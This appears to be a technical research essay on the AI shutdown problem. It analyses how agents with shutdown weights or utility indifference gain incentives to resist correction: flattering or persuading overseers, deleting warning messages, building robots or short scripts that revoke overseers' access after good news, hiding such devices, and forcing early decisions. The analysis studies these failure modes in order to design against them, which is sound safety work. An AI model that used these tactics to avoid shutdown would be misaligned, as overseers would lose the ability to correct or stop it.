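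Successful persuasion works like turning the coin. Afterwards the overseers do intend to continue, so a weight of 0.1 is accurate. The agent can do this without lying. *Human Control* (2023) describes an agent that obeys every shutdown request but avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would do serious harm, even a vigilant overseer has no reason to ask, and that judgment is sound even though the agent arranged the facts behind it.

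Some of this pressure may be welcome, since doing good work is one way to make overseers want to continue. Thornley counts avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user as resistance, but not avoiding it by satisfying the user. The formula for ordinary updating doesn't distinguish between the two. Good work, flattery and dependence affect the result only through the resources they take and their effects on p(o | a) and on the later options, so the agent uses whichever brings the most reassurance for the resources spent. That may be honest work when the overseers can judge the work well, but flattery is likely to take fewer resources when they can't.

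### Refusing to read the signal

So far the agent has judged its future by the weights it will have after the signal. Having it use its present weights until the signal arrives would not remove the incentive to shape signals. At its present weight of 0.2, a later switch from Invest to Finish still looks like a loss of 2.4, and the agent knows that with probability 0.7 it will read a stop signal and switch. It would give up as much as 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.68 to keep the signal from being read, for example by deleting the message or getting the meeting canceled. It would also give up as much as 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 for persuasion, because that makes the switch less likely. In both cases the agent sacrifices value to avoid a switch that would help it on a day with a stop intention.

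In the discussion of the coin, the staple and the paperclip, a commenter recalled Jessica Taylor mentioning a version of the rule that does react to the precursors of shutdown but is not reflectively consistent. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its own decision rule when given the chance to change it. The commenter gave no details, but a planner that judges by its present weights fits the description, since it has a reason to fix its weights in place before any warning arrives.

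The same fault appeared in early designs for agents that learn their values. In the post *Cake, or death!*, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it thinks it equally likely that only cakes have value or that only deaths do. It can first ask its programmer which is true, without penalty. By its present values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake the cake or cause the deaths, which averages 1 by those values. Causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces such behavior to a conflict between learning one's future values and following one's current ones.

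Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent avoids correction. A robot in a small grid is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the robot passes the user, who corrects the error. An agent that foresees the correction and judges it by its present reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans on the false assumption that it will always keep its present objective, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

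An agent may still refuse to ask even if it judges the future by the weights it will hold later. *Cake, or death!* repairs its agent so that it values each outcome by what it will have learned by then, which makes asking worth 2. But if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong and colleagues saw the same behavior in simple agents they trained on a grid version of the career example. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It valued this result at 4.9 because it still gave each career a probability of one half, but its true reward was −0.1.

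In the running example, an agent that never reads the signal keeps its weight of 0.2 and scores 8, compared with 5.64 if it reads the signal and does nothing else. By this reckoning, it would give up as much as 2.36 in score to avoid reading the signal, even more than the planner that judges by its present weights would. This happens because the starting weight doesn't match what the agent believes. If the weight started at 0.66, the agent would score 4.68 without the signal, by finishing, and 5.64 with it, so it would give up as much as 0.96 to read it.

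Matching the starting weights to the agent's beliefs therefore removes this reason to avoid evidence. Neth adds that an agent may still rationally refuse free information if it is not certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent could hardly be certain that it will update this way. The agent with matched weights would also still give up as much as 2.88 to change the overseers' minds.

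## Tying shutdown to good or bad news

An agent with fixed shutdown weights gains nothing from signal shaping, which works by changing those weights. But each weight multiplies the utility the agent expects if shutdown comes at that time, and the agent can raise this utility by changing which outcomes go with which shutdown times. For example, if a plan makes shutdown come early whenever things go badly, then things have gone well whenever the agent runs for a long time. The agent scores this plan highly even if it improves nothing. This is called managing the news, and Soares and colleagues found it in a design that has no shutdown weights.

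### The correction term in utility indifference

Soares and colleagues pointed out that no fixed reward for shutting down stays right for long. An agent that starts out indifferent to a press and then wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than before, so it acquires a reason to prevent one. They therefore adapted Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference, which recalculates the reward for every action. Write N again for the agent's score on its ordinary goal and S for its score on shutting down. Without a press, the agent's utility is N. After a press, it is S plus a correction term

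f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a].

Here a is the action the agent takes before it learns about the button, and E is the expected value. The first part of the correction adds the score the agent would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts the score it expects from shutting down.

Suppose that after some action the agent expects 8 units if nobody presses the button and 3 units from shutting down if somebody does. The correction is 8 − 3 = 5, which makes both cases worth 8, so the action is worth 8 however likely a press is. What the agent does after a press doesn't affect the correction, so it still does best by shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not accept any loss on N, however small, to change the chance of a press. Until it learns about the button, it acts exactly like a maximizer of N that believes nobody will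 press it.

That belief would make an agent careless about its own shutdown. In one of their examples, an agent on a construction site writes the software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery halt safely after a press takes a little extra work. Suppose skipping this work raises the expected N from 8 to 8.1 and lowers the expected S from 3 to −100. The correction rises from 5 to 108.1, so the agent expects 8.1 whether or not the button is pressed, and it skips the work. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explainer, traces a similar fault in Armstrong's original proposal to the minus sign in front of the shutdown score, which compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own shutdown. Shutdown weights avoid this particular fault if early shutdown has a positive weight and the agent's utilities count the damage, because a botched shutdown then lowers its score.

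### The coin and the arm

In the second example from Soares and colleagues, the agent will see the result of a fair coin toss and the state of the button. Heads is worth 10 units of N and tails is worth nothing. The agent can either watch or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, a press is independent of the coin, so given no press it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the arm switches it off after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so given no press the agent expects 10, and the correction term makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units to do so, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

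The same reasoning favors wild gambles, because the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed after every result except the best one and then expect the best one. Conversely, if an arm already presses the button after heads, the agent expects nothing given no press, so it would give up almost 5 units to remove the arm. Soares and colleagues worried more about the implications for people. If an agent's programmers would stop it after news it considers very good, it has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that cannot reach its own button may commit to acting destructively after any disappointment, so that the programmers press the button for it.

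Fixed weights do not prevent this. Arbital considers an AI that gives a press a fixed weight of 0.25 and so rates each action by

0.75 × E[N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[S | press; a].

In one example, an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth, which would be very bad for N. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. If the button isn't pressed, the asteroid misses, so the AI acts as though it had cut the chance of an impact to 25 percent. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75 percent chance of winning. The weights stay the same in both examples.

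Making the weight match the real chance of a press doesn't help either. Arbital examines a rule under which the AI looks for an action that is best at a weight equal to the true chance of a press given that action. There may be no such action. Suppose the weight starts at 10 percent and an impact is equally bad under both scores. Pressing the button only if the asteroid hits seems to reduce the chance of an impact to 10 percent, but this plan makes a press 99 percent likely. At a weight of 99 percent, the AI does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1 percent likely. At a weight of 1 percent, the first plan looks better again, so the AI never settles on a plan.

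### Lewis and Newcomb's Problem

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute about rational choice. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, the philosopher David Lewis (1988) objected to what is now called evidential decision theory, the best-known decision theory of the time, because it ignores causes. The theory rates an act by how glad one would be to learn that one had done it. In some cases, he wrote, it recommends getting good news about matters one cannot control.

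Gallow explains the objection in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* with a game-show version of Newcomb's Problem. The first door hides either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second hides $10,000. The contestant may open both. Before the show, the producers predicted the contestant's choice with software that is right 51 percent of the time. They put the $1,000,000 behind the first door only if the software predicted that the contestant would leave the second door shut. A contestant who learns that they opened only the first door should expect $510,000, and one who learns that they opened both should expect $500,000, so evidential decision theory recommends opening only the first. But the money is already in place, so opening both doors brings $10,000 more whatever the software predicted.

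The agent that builds the arm makes a similar mistake, since it treats good news about the coin as an achievement. But the contestant conditions on their own choice, while the agent conditions on the state of the button. Thornley points out that an agent can therefore manage the news even if it follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. The arm causes presses to coincide with tails, and the agent's utility function rewards that coincidence. Changing the agent's decision theory would not be enough, because the fault is in how the design evaluates outcomes given a press or no press. Soares and colleagues suggested replacing this conditioning with some form of counterfactual reasoning, but left the idea for future work.

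Gallow thinks some news is worth managing. Suppose Death has predicted whether a traveler will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. A traveler who goes to Damascus has a 10 percent chance of avoiding him, and one who goes to Aleppo has a 40 percent chance. Choosing Aleppo is good news about how much good the choice itself will do, and Gallow argues that the traveler should take this into account. An agent should still give no weight to news about what the world had already provided. The result of the coin toss is news of this kind, so building the arm would be a mistake on this view too.

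### A robot that resists after a promising toss

Thornley adapts the coin case to agents that satisfy Neutrality+, and in his version the agent's device does bring in money. The agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps and sees a coin toss at the first. After a poor toss, it will earn nothing at the third timestep and then shut down. After a promising toss, it would earn $3 at the third timestep, but its overseers will probably shut it down before then. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist the agent's shutdown if the toss is promising.

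| Outcome | Total earned | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor toss, late shutdown | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promising toss, early shutdown | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Promising toss, late shutdown | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If shutdown comes early, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late and there is no robot, the toss was poor in five cases out of six, so the agent expects 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 5 = $2.50. With the robot, the toss was poor in only five cases out of nine, and the agent expects 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 5 = $3.33. The robot is better if shutdown comes late and no worse if it comes early, so if it costs nothing, even plain Neutrality implies that the agent will build it.

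If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ gives 2 + 2.50 = 4.50 without the robot and 2 + 3.33 = 5.33 with it, so the agent would pay up to $0.42 at each length for the robot. An ordinary maximizer would pay up to $0.90, because the robot raises real average earnings from $2.30 to $3.20. Fixed weights removed the incentive to jam the button in the running example, but here they only cut the incentive by about half.

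A designer who wants the agent to make long-term investments will give early shutdown a low weight, which makes the robot more attractive. If that weight is 0.2, the most the agent would give up rises from $0.42 to 0.8 × $0.83 ≈ $0.67.

### Thornley's case for not worrying

Thornley accepts that managing the news is a downside of Neutrality+, but he doubts it will cause serious problems in practice. His first reason is that it requires the agent to commit in advance. Suppose the agent has no robot and has already seen a promising toss. Letting the overseers act will earn it $1 from then on if shutdown comes early and $4 if shutdown comes late. Resisting makes late shutdown much more likely but costs $1 of resources, leaving $0 or $3. The agent would be $1 worse off whether shutdown came early or late, so it doesn't resist. The robot therefore has to do something the agent itself would refuse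 to do at that point, so an agent that cannot bind itself, or something it controls, cannot manage the news.

How much this helps depends on how hard such a commitment is to make. Thornley argues elsewhere in the paper that an agent would struggle to create helpers that resist shutdown. Perfect copies of itself would share its neutrality, and making helpers without that neutrality would probably require a training process, which might produce something the agent didn't want. But the commitment device could be a short script rather than an agent. A script that waits for a promising result and then revokes the overseers' access would do the robot's job without having any preferences. An agent that can write and schedule programs could easily make one, unless its overseers restrict what its programs can access.

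An agent might also bind itself by changing its own preferences. Thornley describes two options that each earn $1 in a short life. The first has a 20 percent chance of a long life, in which it earns $6. The second has an 80 percent chance of a long life, in which it earns $5. The agent ignores these chances, so it prefers the first option for its higher earnings in a long life. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a long life worth $1. Before the toss, the agent prefers the second option, because its expected earnings given a long life are $2.78, compared with $1.83 for the first.

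This reversal violates Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, and it could expose the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but add up to a guaranteed loss. The agent might rewrite its preferences to avoid such losses, and the new preferences might favor resisting shutdown. Thornley replies that rewriting them is likely to be difficult and resource-intensive for the agent, and that people can make it more so.

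Cost can also stop the agent from building the robot. If building it costs $1 at the first timestep, the total with the robot drops from 5.33 to 3.33, below the 4.50 without it, so the agent doesn't build it. At 40 cents, the total is 4.53 and the agent does. In the ordinary case, any cost stops an agent from resisting shutdown, provided that resisting has no benefit at either length. To stop this agent from building the robot, the cost has to exceed a threshold that rises with the stakes. If a promising toss offered $300 instead of $3, the agent would give up about $42 at each length to build the robot. A script that costs a few cents to write costs the same in both cases, so cost protects the overseers least when the stakes are high.

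An agent that does make a commitment will choose the cheapest method, and Thornley expects this method to be overt. In his example, the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1 percent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99 percent chance. The agent prefers to build openly because this saves 50 cents at both of the longer lengths, and the near certainty of immediate shutdown doesn't count against it. The overseers then notice and stop it. (If a dollar counts equally at every length, it would actually build neither robot, since even 50 cents is above the threshold of 42.)

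This argument relies on the overseers stopping the agent. If they only dismantle the robot and let the agent carry on, the agent loses the benefit it wanted at the later length. Suppose building openly costs 10 cents but the overseers always remove the robot, while building secretly costs 20 cents and works. The totals are 4.50 − 0.20 = 4.30 for building openly and 5.33 − 0.40 = 4.93 for building secretly, so the agent hides the robot. Overseers who find such a device should therefore remove it and shut the agent down. They also need to look for devices nobody tried to hide, since a short script among thousands of others is easy to miss.

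Finally, Thornley argues that even if the cheapest commitment is covert, it will probably be fairly benign, because the agent can do better than it would with the robot by committing to shut itself down immediately after a poor toss. A late shutdown then happens only after a promising toss, when the agent earns $5. Its total for early and late shutdown is 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 5.33 with the robot. (The immediate shutdown adds a third, shorter length, which is worth the same $1 under every plan.) Adding the robot would now gain nothing, since a late shutdown is already worth $5, so any cost would rule it out. In general, he expects the agent to commit to immediate shutdown after all but the very best news. A further commitment to resist shutdown after the very best news would gain the agent little, and the agent would rarely need to act on it.

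Such an agent may be safe, but it isn't very useful. In the example, it stops early after half of all tosses, and its real average earnings fall from $2.30 to $1.80. An agent that shut down after everything but the best possible news would do hardly any work.

The agent must also have a harmless way to shut itself down. If only the overseers can send the shutdown signal, the agent has to make them send it after bad news, and the easiest way might be the destructive acts that worried Soares and colleagues. A button that the agent can press itself would remove that reason for doing damage. It would also help the overseers notice the problem, because they would see the agent switch itself off whenever its prospects were poor.

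### Survival as evidence

An agent that builds an arm or a robot creates a link between shutdown and good or bad outcomes. Sometimes the link already exists, as in Thornley's Evidence of Power case, the variant of the paperclip case in which surviving after resistance would be evidence that the agent is powerful. With equal scales, Neutrality+ favors resisting in that case by 10 paperclips to 4.

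Plain Neutrality does not settle the choice in this case, since allowing shutdown is better in the short life and resisting is better in the long one. The designer could prevent resistance by changing the weights, but only by giving the short life more than seven eighths of the total weight, and an agent with such weights would pass up most long-term investments.

Thornley expects the agent to make only a token effort to resist shutdown. In his example, this effort would raise the chance of a long life from 0.1 to 0.1001, and the agent would make 11 paperclips if it did have a long life. Resisting in earnest would raise that chance to 0.9.

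He also points out that survival can be good news about the overseers. If the agent allows shutdown and they leave it running, this suggests they will let it pursue its goals. With equal scales, allowing shutdown beats resisting in earnest if the agent would then expect to make more than 8 paperclips at the second timestep, instead of the 2 in the original case. To beat the token effort, it would need to expect more than 9. Thornley thinks evidence about people will usually outweigh evidence about power, because agents will be less certain of what people will allow than of their own abilities.

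This is plausible for an experienced agent whose goals people can tolerate. But a paperclip maximizer that finds itself still running might conclude that nobody has noticed what it is doing, which would give it little evidence about what people will allow once they notice. A newly deployed agent may also be quite unsure of its own abilities.

Both kinds of evidence matter less as the agent learns more about its overseers and itself, whereas resisting always takes resources. Thornley adds that people can make resisting worse for the agent by training it to dislike resisting, even if the training works only patchily, or by pledging to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist. In the paperclip case, with equal scales, these measures would have to reduce the agent's total over the two lengths by more than 6 paperclips to stop it from resisting in earnest, and by more than 7 to stop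 the token effort.

### When the weights respond to evidence

Signal shaping and managing the news change different parts of the agent's calculation, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. Fixing the weights stops signal shaping, but an agent with fixed weights can still manage the news if it can commit in advance. If the weights respond to evidence, the agent can link shutdown to its prospects without committing in advance.

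Suppose an agent has good days and poor days equally often. On a good day it can choose between the two jobs in the running example. On a poor day it has only one job, which is worth 4 if shutdown comes tonight and 1 if shutdown comes tomorrow.

| | Shutdown tonight | Shutdown tomorrow | Score when the overseers are calm (weight 0.1 on tonight) | Score when they are alarmed (weight 0.9 on tonight) |
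|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good day: Finish | 4 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Good day: Invest | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Poor day: small job | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The first agent gives shutdown tonight a fixed weight of 0.5. If the timing of shutdown doesn't depend on the kind of day, the agent scores 5 on a good day and 2.5 on a poor one, an average of 3.75. If it could arrange to be shut down tonight on every poor day and tomorrow on every good day, it would expect 4 given shutdown tonight and 10 given shutdown tomorrow, an average of 7. But it has to arrange this before it knows what kind of day it is. Once it knows, its score is 5 or 2.5 no matter when shutdown is likely to come, so it has no reason to influence the overseers.

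An agent whose weight rises to 0.9 when the overseers are alarmed and falls to 0.1 when they are calm does have a reason to influence them. On a good day it scores 9 if they are calm and 4.2 if they are alarmed, so it tries to calm them. On a poor day it scores 1.3 if they are calm and 3.7 if they are alarmed, so it tries to alarm them. It can decide after seeing which kind of day it is, and it needs no robot or script to bind it. Thornley's most important safeguard, the need to commit in advance, therefore doesn't apply.

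A designer could not detect this behavior from the average weight on shutdown tonight. If the overseers are alarmed on half of all days, regardless of the agent's prospects, the agent averages 4.55. If they are alarmed on every poor day and no good day, it averages 6.35. The weight averages 0.5 in both cases because the overseers are alarmed half the time. The designer would have to check whether their alarm depends on the agent's prospects. Even if it does, that would not prove manipulation, because an agent that honestly reported poor prospects might alarm its overseers on the same days.

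## Limiting which evidence counts and how far

An agent whose weights respond to everything its overseers do has a reason to influence all of it. Partial updating weakens that reason by giving up some of the evidence. A designer can filter the signals, so that the weights respond only to those the agent cannot influence, or damp the response, so that every signal moves the weights less than full updating would.

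### Signals the agent cannot influence

A signal passes the filter if it would have been the same whatever the agent did.

| Signal | Could the agent have changed it? | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement date fixed before deployment | No | When the overseers planned to stop it |
| Rated lifetime of the hardware | No | Roughly when they will replace the machine |
| Legal deadline | Rarely | The latest date on which they may run it |
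| Standing rule on when to stop | Not the rule, but often its trigger | What would make them stop it |
| Announcement made today | Often, by influencing the decision behind it | Their current plan |
| Tone of an email | Yes | Their mood, perhaps well before they decide |
| Incident report | Yes, through its conduct and perhaps its logs | A likely reason for stopping it |

Some of these signals are only partly safe to use. Suppose the overseers have a standing rule to stop the agent after a second incident. The weights can safely reflect the rule and how often such incidents happen to comparable agents. If they also respond to news of a first incident, the agent has a reason to hide it. The weights can also safely reflect the hardware's rated lifetime, but not its measured wear, because the agent can reduce wear by using its machine more gently. Either figure matters only if the overseers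 plan to send the shutdown signal when the machine wears out, since a breakdown is not a shutdown under Thornley's definition. Even a retirement date fixed before deployment can be unsafe to use if the overseers chose it after watching the agent in tests.

The designer also has to specify which version of a signal counts. Armstrong and colleagues compare an agent that maximizes the reward written in an envelope an hour ago with one that maximizes whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now. The second agent can write its own reward. Similarly, a maintenance calendar passes the filter as it stood at deployment, but today's calendar fails if the agent can edit it or ask someone else to. An agent that relies on the old version will plan badly when the overseers reschedule maintenance.

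The safest signals are often the least informative, because overseers who stop an agent early usually do so over what it did or what they have come to think of it, and the agent can influence both. In the running example, the overseers decide to stop the agent on one day in eight. Suppose they entered half of those days in a calendar before deployment and decide on the others as worries arise. An agent that responds only to the calendar finishes the small job on the listed days and invests on the rest, which averages 8.2 units a day. It would average 8 with fixed weights and 8.4 if it responded to every warning, so using only the calendar keeps half of the gain.

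A designer who already has the calendar could get the same result without updating by giving the agent a separate fixed weight for each day. Filtering helps only when the agent learns a fixed fact later, for instance because the overseers keep the date confidential for a while. The weights should then start from the agent's own odds for the possible dates, or the agent may again have a reason not to look at the date.

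The filter is attractive partly because its test is causal rather than moral. It doesn't require distinguishing between manipulating a user and satisfying one, which Thornley expects to be harder to train into an agent because the distinction depends on complex human preferences. The filter excludes reassurance the agent earned by good work as well as reassurance it got by flattery.

Whether a signal is safe to use depends on the agent's powers as well as on the signal. An agent that answers customer queries cannot move a legal deadline, but one that drafts a company's submissions to a regulator might. The hardware's rated lifetime stops being a safe signal once the agent chooses which hardware to buy. The designer therefore has to sort the signals again whenever the agent gets a new tool or job, and should give no weight to any signal that hasn't been sorted.

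### Moving the weights part of the way

Damping lets the agent use signals that would fail the filter. In the running example, the weight on shutdown tonight starts at 0.2, and a full update would move it to 0.9 after a stop signal or 0.1 after a continue signal. With damping,

new weight = 0.2 + k × (weight after a full update − 0.2),

where k is a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent switches from Invest to Finish only when its weight exceeds 0.5. After a stop signal, this requires 0.2 + 0.7k > 0.5, so k must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43.

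The incentive to persuade the overseers appears much sooner. As before, persuasion cuts the chance of a stop signal from 0.7 to 0.1.

| k | Weight after a stop signal | Choice after a stop signal | Most the agent would give up to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Invest | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | Invest | 1.2 |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | Tie | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Finish | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Finish | 2.88 |

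At k = 0.25, the agent invests after either signal, so it behaves exactly as if it had not updated, and the designer gains nothing from the update. But investing scores 8.25 after a continue signal and 6.25 after a stop signal, so the agent would give up 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units to make a continue signal more likely.

When k is just above 3/7, the agent makes the same choices as a full updater but would give up about 2.06 to persuade, compared with 2.88 under a full update. Damping solves the problem only if the least the agent must give up to persuade effectively is between these two figures. Above 2.88, even a full updater won't persuade. Below 2.06, any k that makes the agent heed the warning also makes it willing to persuade. A reassuring email falls below this range because sending one requires giving up almost nothing.

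The designer also has to choose k without knowing every job and warning the agent will face. If a full update on a milder stop signal would move the weight only to 0.6, the agent will respond only if k exceeds 0.75. After the original stop signal, a job for which the agent should switch at a weight of 0.3 requires a k of only 1/7, while one for which it should switch at 0.8 requires 6/7.

Economists use the damped formula to model conservatism, the tendency to put too much weight on prior beliefs. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) derives the formula from a condition on preferences and shows that it can make people abandon their own plans. In the paper's example, someone prefers coal to alternative energy but concedes that alternative energy is better if climate change is occurring. After learning that scientists agree it is occurring, this person may still prefer coal.

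The agent with k = 0.25 does much the same. Before the day starts, its starting weight implies a one-in-eight chance of a stop signal. At those odds, heeding the signal is worth 8.4 and always investing is worth 8. But when the stop signal comes, Invest scores 6.25 and Finish 5.25, so the agent invests. If it foresees this, it would give up as much as 0.4 units to commit itself in advance to choosing Finish after a stop signal. A designer worried about the agent managing the news would rather not give it a reason to learn how to bind itself this way.

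Damping can also follow from ordinary doubt about a source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* considers someone who thinks a signal may have come from an uninformative process. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), the resulting belief lies between the prior and the full Bayesian update, and k is the probability, given the signal, that the source was sound. Suppose the agent trusts the source with probability one half, and an unsound source would send stop and continue signals equally often. A sound source sends stop signals only one time in eight, so k is

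(0.5 × 0.125) / (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2

for a stop signal. The same calculation gives about 0.64 for a continue signal. The agent discounts the alarm more heavily because alarms from a sound source are rare. Its weight rises only to 0.34, and it keeps investing.

A designer would probably prefer the opposite, an agent that takes alarms seriously and distrusts reassurance. Kovach's formula allows this because it lets the degree of conservatism vary with the signal. At the extreme, the agent updates fully on a stop signal and ignores a continue signal. It would still give up 0.6 × (8 − 4.2) = 2.28 to persuade its overseers. It would also prefer not to read their signal, because by its own starting odds reading it is worth 0.125 × 4.2 + 0.875 × 8 = 7.525 and not reading it is worth 8.

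The best argument for damping comes from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which models a decision-maker, such as a bank, whose terms depend on data that applicants can manipulate, such as a credit score. The more the terms depend on the data, the more applicants manipulate it. Some are better at this than others, so the data becomes less informative. If the bank keeps re-estimating its rule, it may settle on a sensitivity of, say, 0.7, which best fits the data produced under that rule. Frankel and Kartik prove that the bank should commit to a lower sensitivity that is still above zero, perhaps 0.6. A small cut from 0.7 hardly worsens the fit, but it reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative.

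This supports choosing a k below 1 where the agent can inflate or forge its signals, but offers less support where the agent changes its overseers' minds. In the model, manipulation doesn't change an applicant's real creditworthiness. Persuaded overseers, however, really do intend to continue, so damping does not make their signals more accurate. The bank also cares only about accuracy and can tolerate the manipulation that remains, whereas the designer wants the agent not to manipulate its overseers at all. Finally, the bank has to keep its sensitivity low even when new data might justify raising it, for example from 0.6 to 0.75. Engineers who tune k on the agent's records would likewise find its warnings more reliable than the agent assumes, and would be inclined to raise k.

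### Unriggable and uninfluenceable weights

Two definitions from research on reward learning make the comparison between filtering and damping more exact. Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in that history, the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same for every policy it could follow. The process is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment has fixed probabilities for the reward functions, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

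*Reward function learning* splits unriggability into two requirements. The learning process must be Bayesian, so that the current estimate equals the average of later estimates, and it must not depend on the agent's policy.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss shutdown weights, and the adaptation here is not theirs. It is a short step, because putting weights on shutdown times amounts to choosing a utility function, namely the weighted sum of the utilities at each trajectory-length. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed by its last decision, let wₜ(h) be its weight on shutdown at time t after that history, and let π be its policy. The weights are unriggable if, from every point in the agent's life and for every t, the average

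Σₕ p(h | π) wₜ(h)

is the same for every π. They are uninfluenceable if there is some fact F that the agent cannot affect, and a fixed table g(t | F) of weights for each possible F, such that

wₜ(h) = Σ_F p(F | h) g(t | F).

In both formulas, p must represent the agent's realistic beliefs. If p came from the shutdown weights, an agent could pass the test while fully expecting persuasion to work.

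A confidential retirement date passes both tests, with F as the date, but damping fails both. In the running example, the weight averages 0.2 + 0.46k if the agent does nothing and 0.2 − 0.02k if it persuades. The difference is 0.48k, which is zero only when the agent doesn't update at all.

Unriggable weights rule out the crudest sacrifices. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. The same argument applies to weights on trajectory-lengths. Suppose that at each trajectory-length t, every possible result of plan A is worth more than some number gₜ, and every possible result of plan B is worth less. Because the average weight on each length is the same under both plans, A scores more than the weighted sum of the gₜ and B scores less, so the agent never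 chooses B.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent's beliefs about a fact it cannot affect have the same average whatever it does. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, however. Suppose a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child decides the career by choosing which parent to ask, rather than learning a fact that was already settled.

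Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that holds an opinion about the right career and speaks through whichever parent is asked. A child who asks only one parent could not tell this case from the original.

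The post then shows why the difference still matters. If the child finds one parent's diary, the two parents may no longer seem equally likely to say "banker", and the child can steer the result by choosing whom to ask. A ghost's diary would change the expected answer from both parents equally.

The same could happen with two overseers, Ana and Ben, if either can settle whether the agent stops tonight. At first the agent thinks each is equally likely to say "stop", so it gains nothing by choosing between them. Then it reads their notes and concludes that Ana would say "stop" with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.4. With full updating, asking Ana is worth 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.16 and asking Ben is worth 7.08, so the agent would give up as much as 1.92 to ask Ben instead. A design can therefore pass the test for riggability at first and fail it later, just because the agent has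 learned more about its overseers. Ana and Ben could prevent this by agreeing on an answer before either gives it.

### Forcing an early decision

An unriggable process can still reward interference, even when the agent has no idea which option its overseers favor. *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot that will either tidy or cook, depending on a switch. A human will set the switch in an hour and is equally likely to choose either task. If the robot sets the switch at random now, the odds stay the same, but it can start work an hour earlier.

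A shutdown agent has a similar incentive. Suppose the overseers in the running example will not decide whether to stop the agent until after it has chosen its job. The agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that they will decide to stop it, and its weight on shutdown tonight is 0.66, which matches its beliefs. It finishes the small job, which is worth 4.68. Now suppose the agent gets them to decide at once by a lottery with the same odds. The result moves its weight to 0.9 or 0.1, just as reading a decision they had already made would. Its average score rises to 5.64, as it did in that case, while its average weight is still 0.66. The agent would therefore give up to 0.96 units to force an early decision.

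The gain comes from the shape of the agent's best score, which is the larger of 6 − 2w and 10 − 10w. As w increases, the score falls steeply until w = 0.5, then more gently, so the average of two points on either side of this bend lies above the curve. *rigged reward learning* plots the same kind of curve for reward functions in general, and one distance on the graph represents both the incentive to learn and the incentive to randomize.

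The overseers, however, make worse decisions if they decide early. Suppose they would have spent the afternoon checking the agent for a fault and stopped it only if they found one. A lottery with the same odds lets a faulty agent continue in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of cases and stops a sound one in another 21 percent. An agent could cause similar errors without a lottery by pressing for an answer by noon or calling a vote before the evidence is in.

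Armstrong and colleagues found that the agent also preferred quick answers in another run of their grid experiment. All four combinations of parental answers were equally likely, and the father stood closer than the mother. The agent learned to ask the father and scored 5.2 by its own measure, but only 2.45 when the mother's answer was treated as correct, as the experimenters had intended. An agent that learned only from the mother scored 5.0. A shutdown agent with several overseers might similarly go to whoever decides fastest.

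A constant average permits complete reversals too. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

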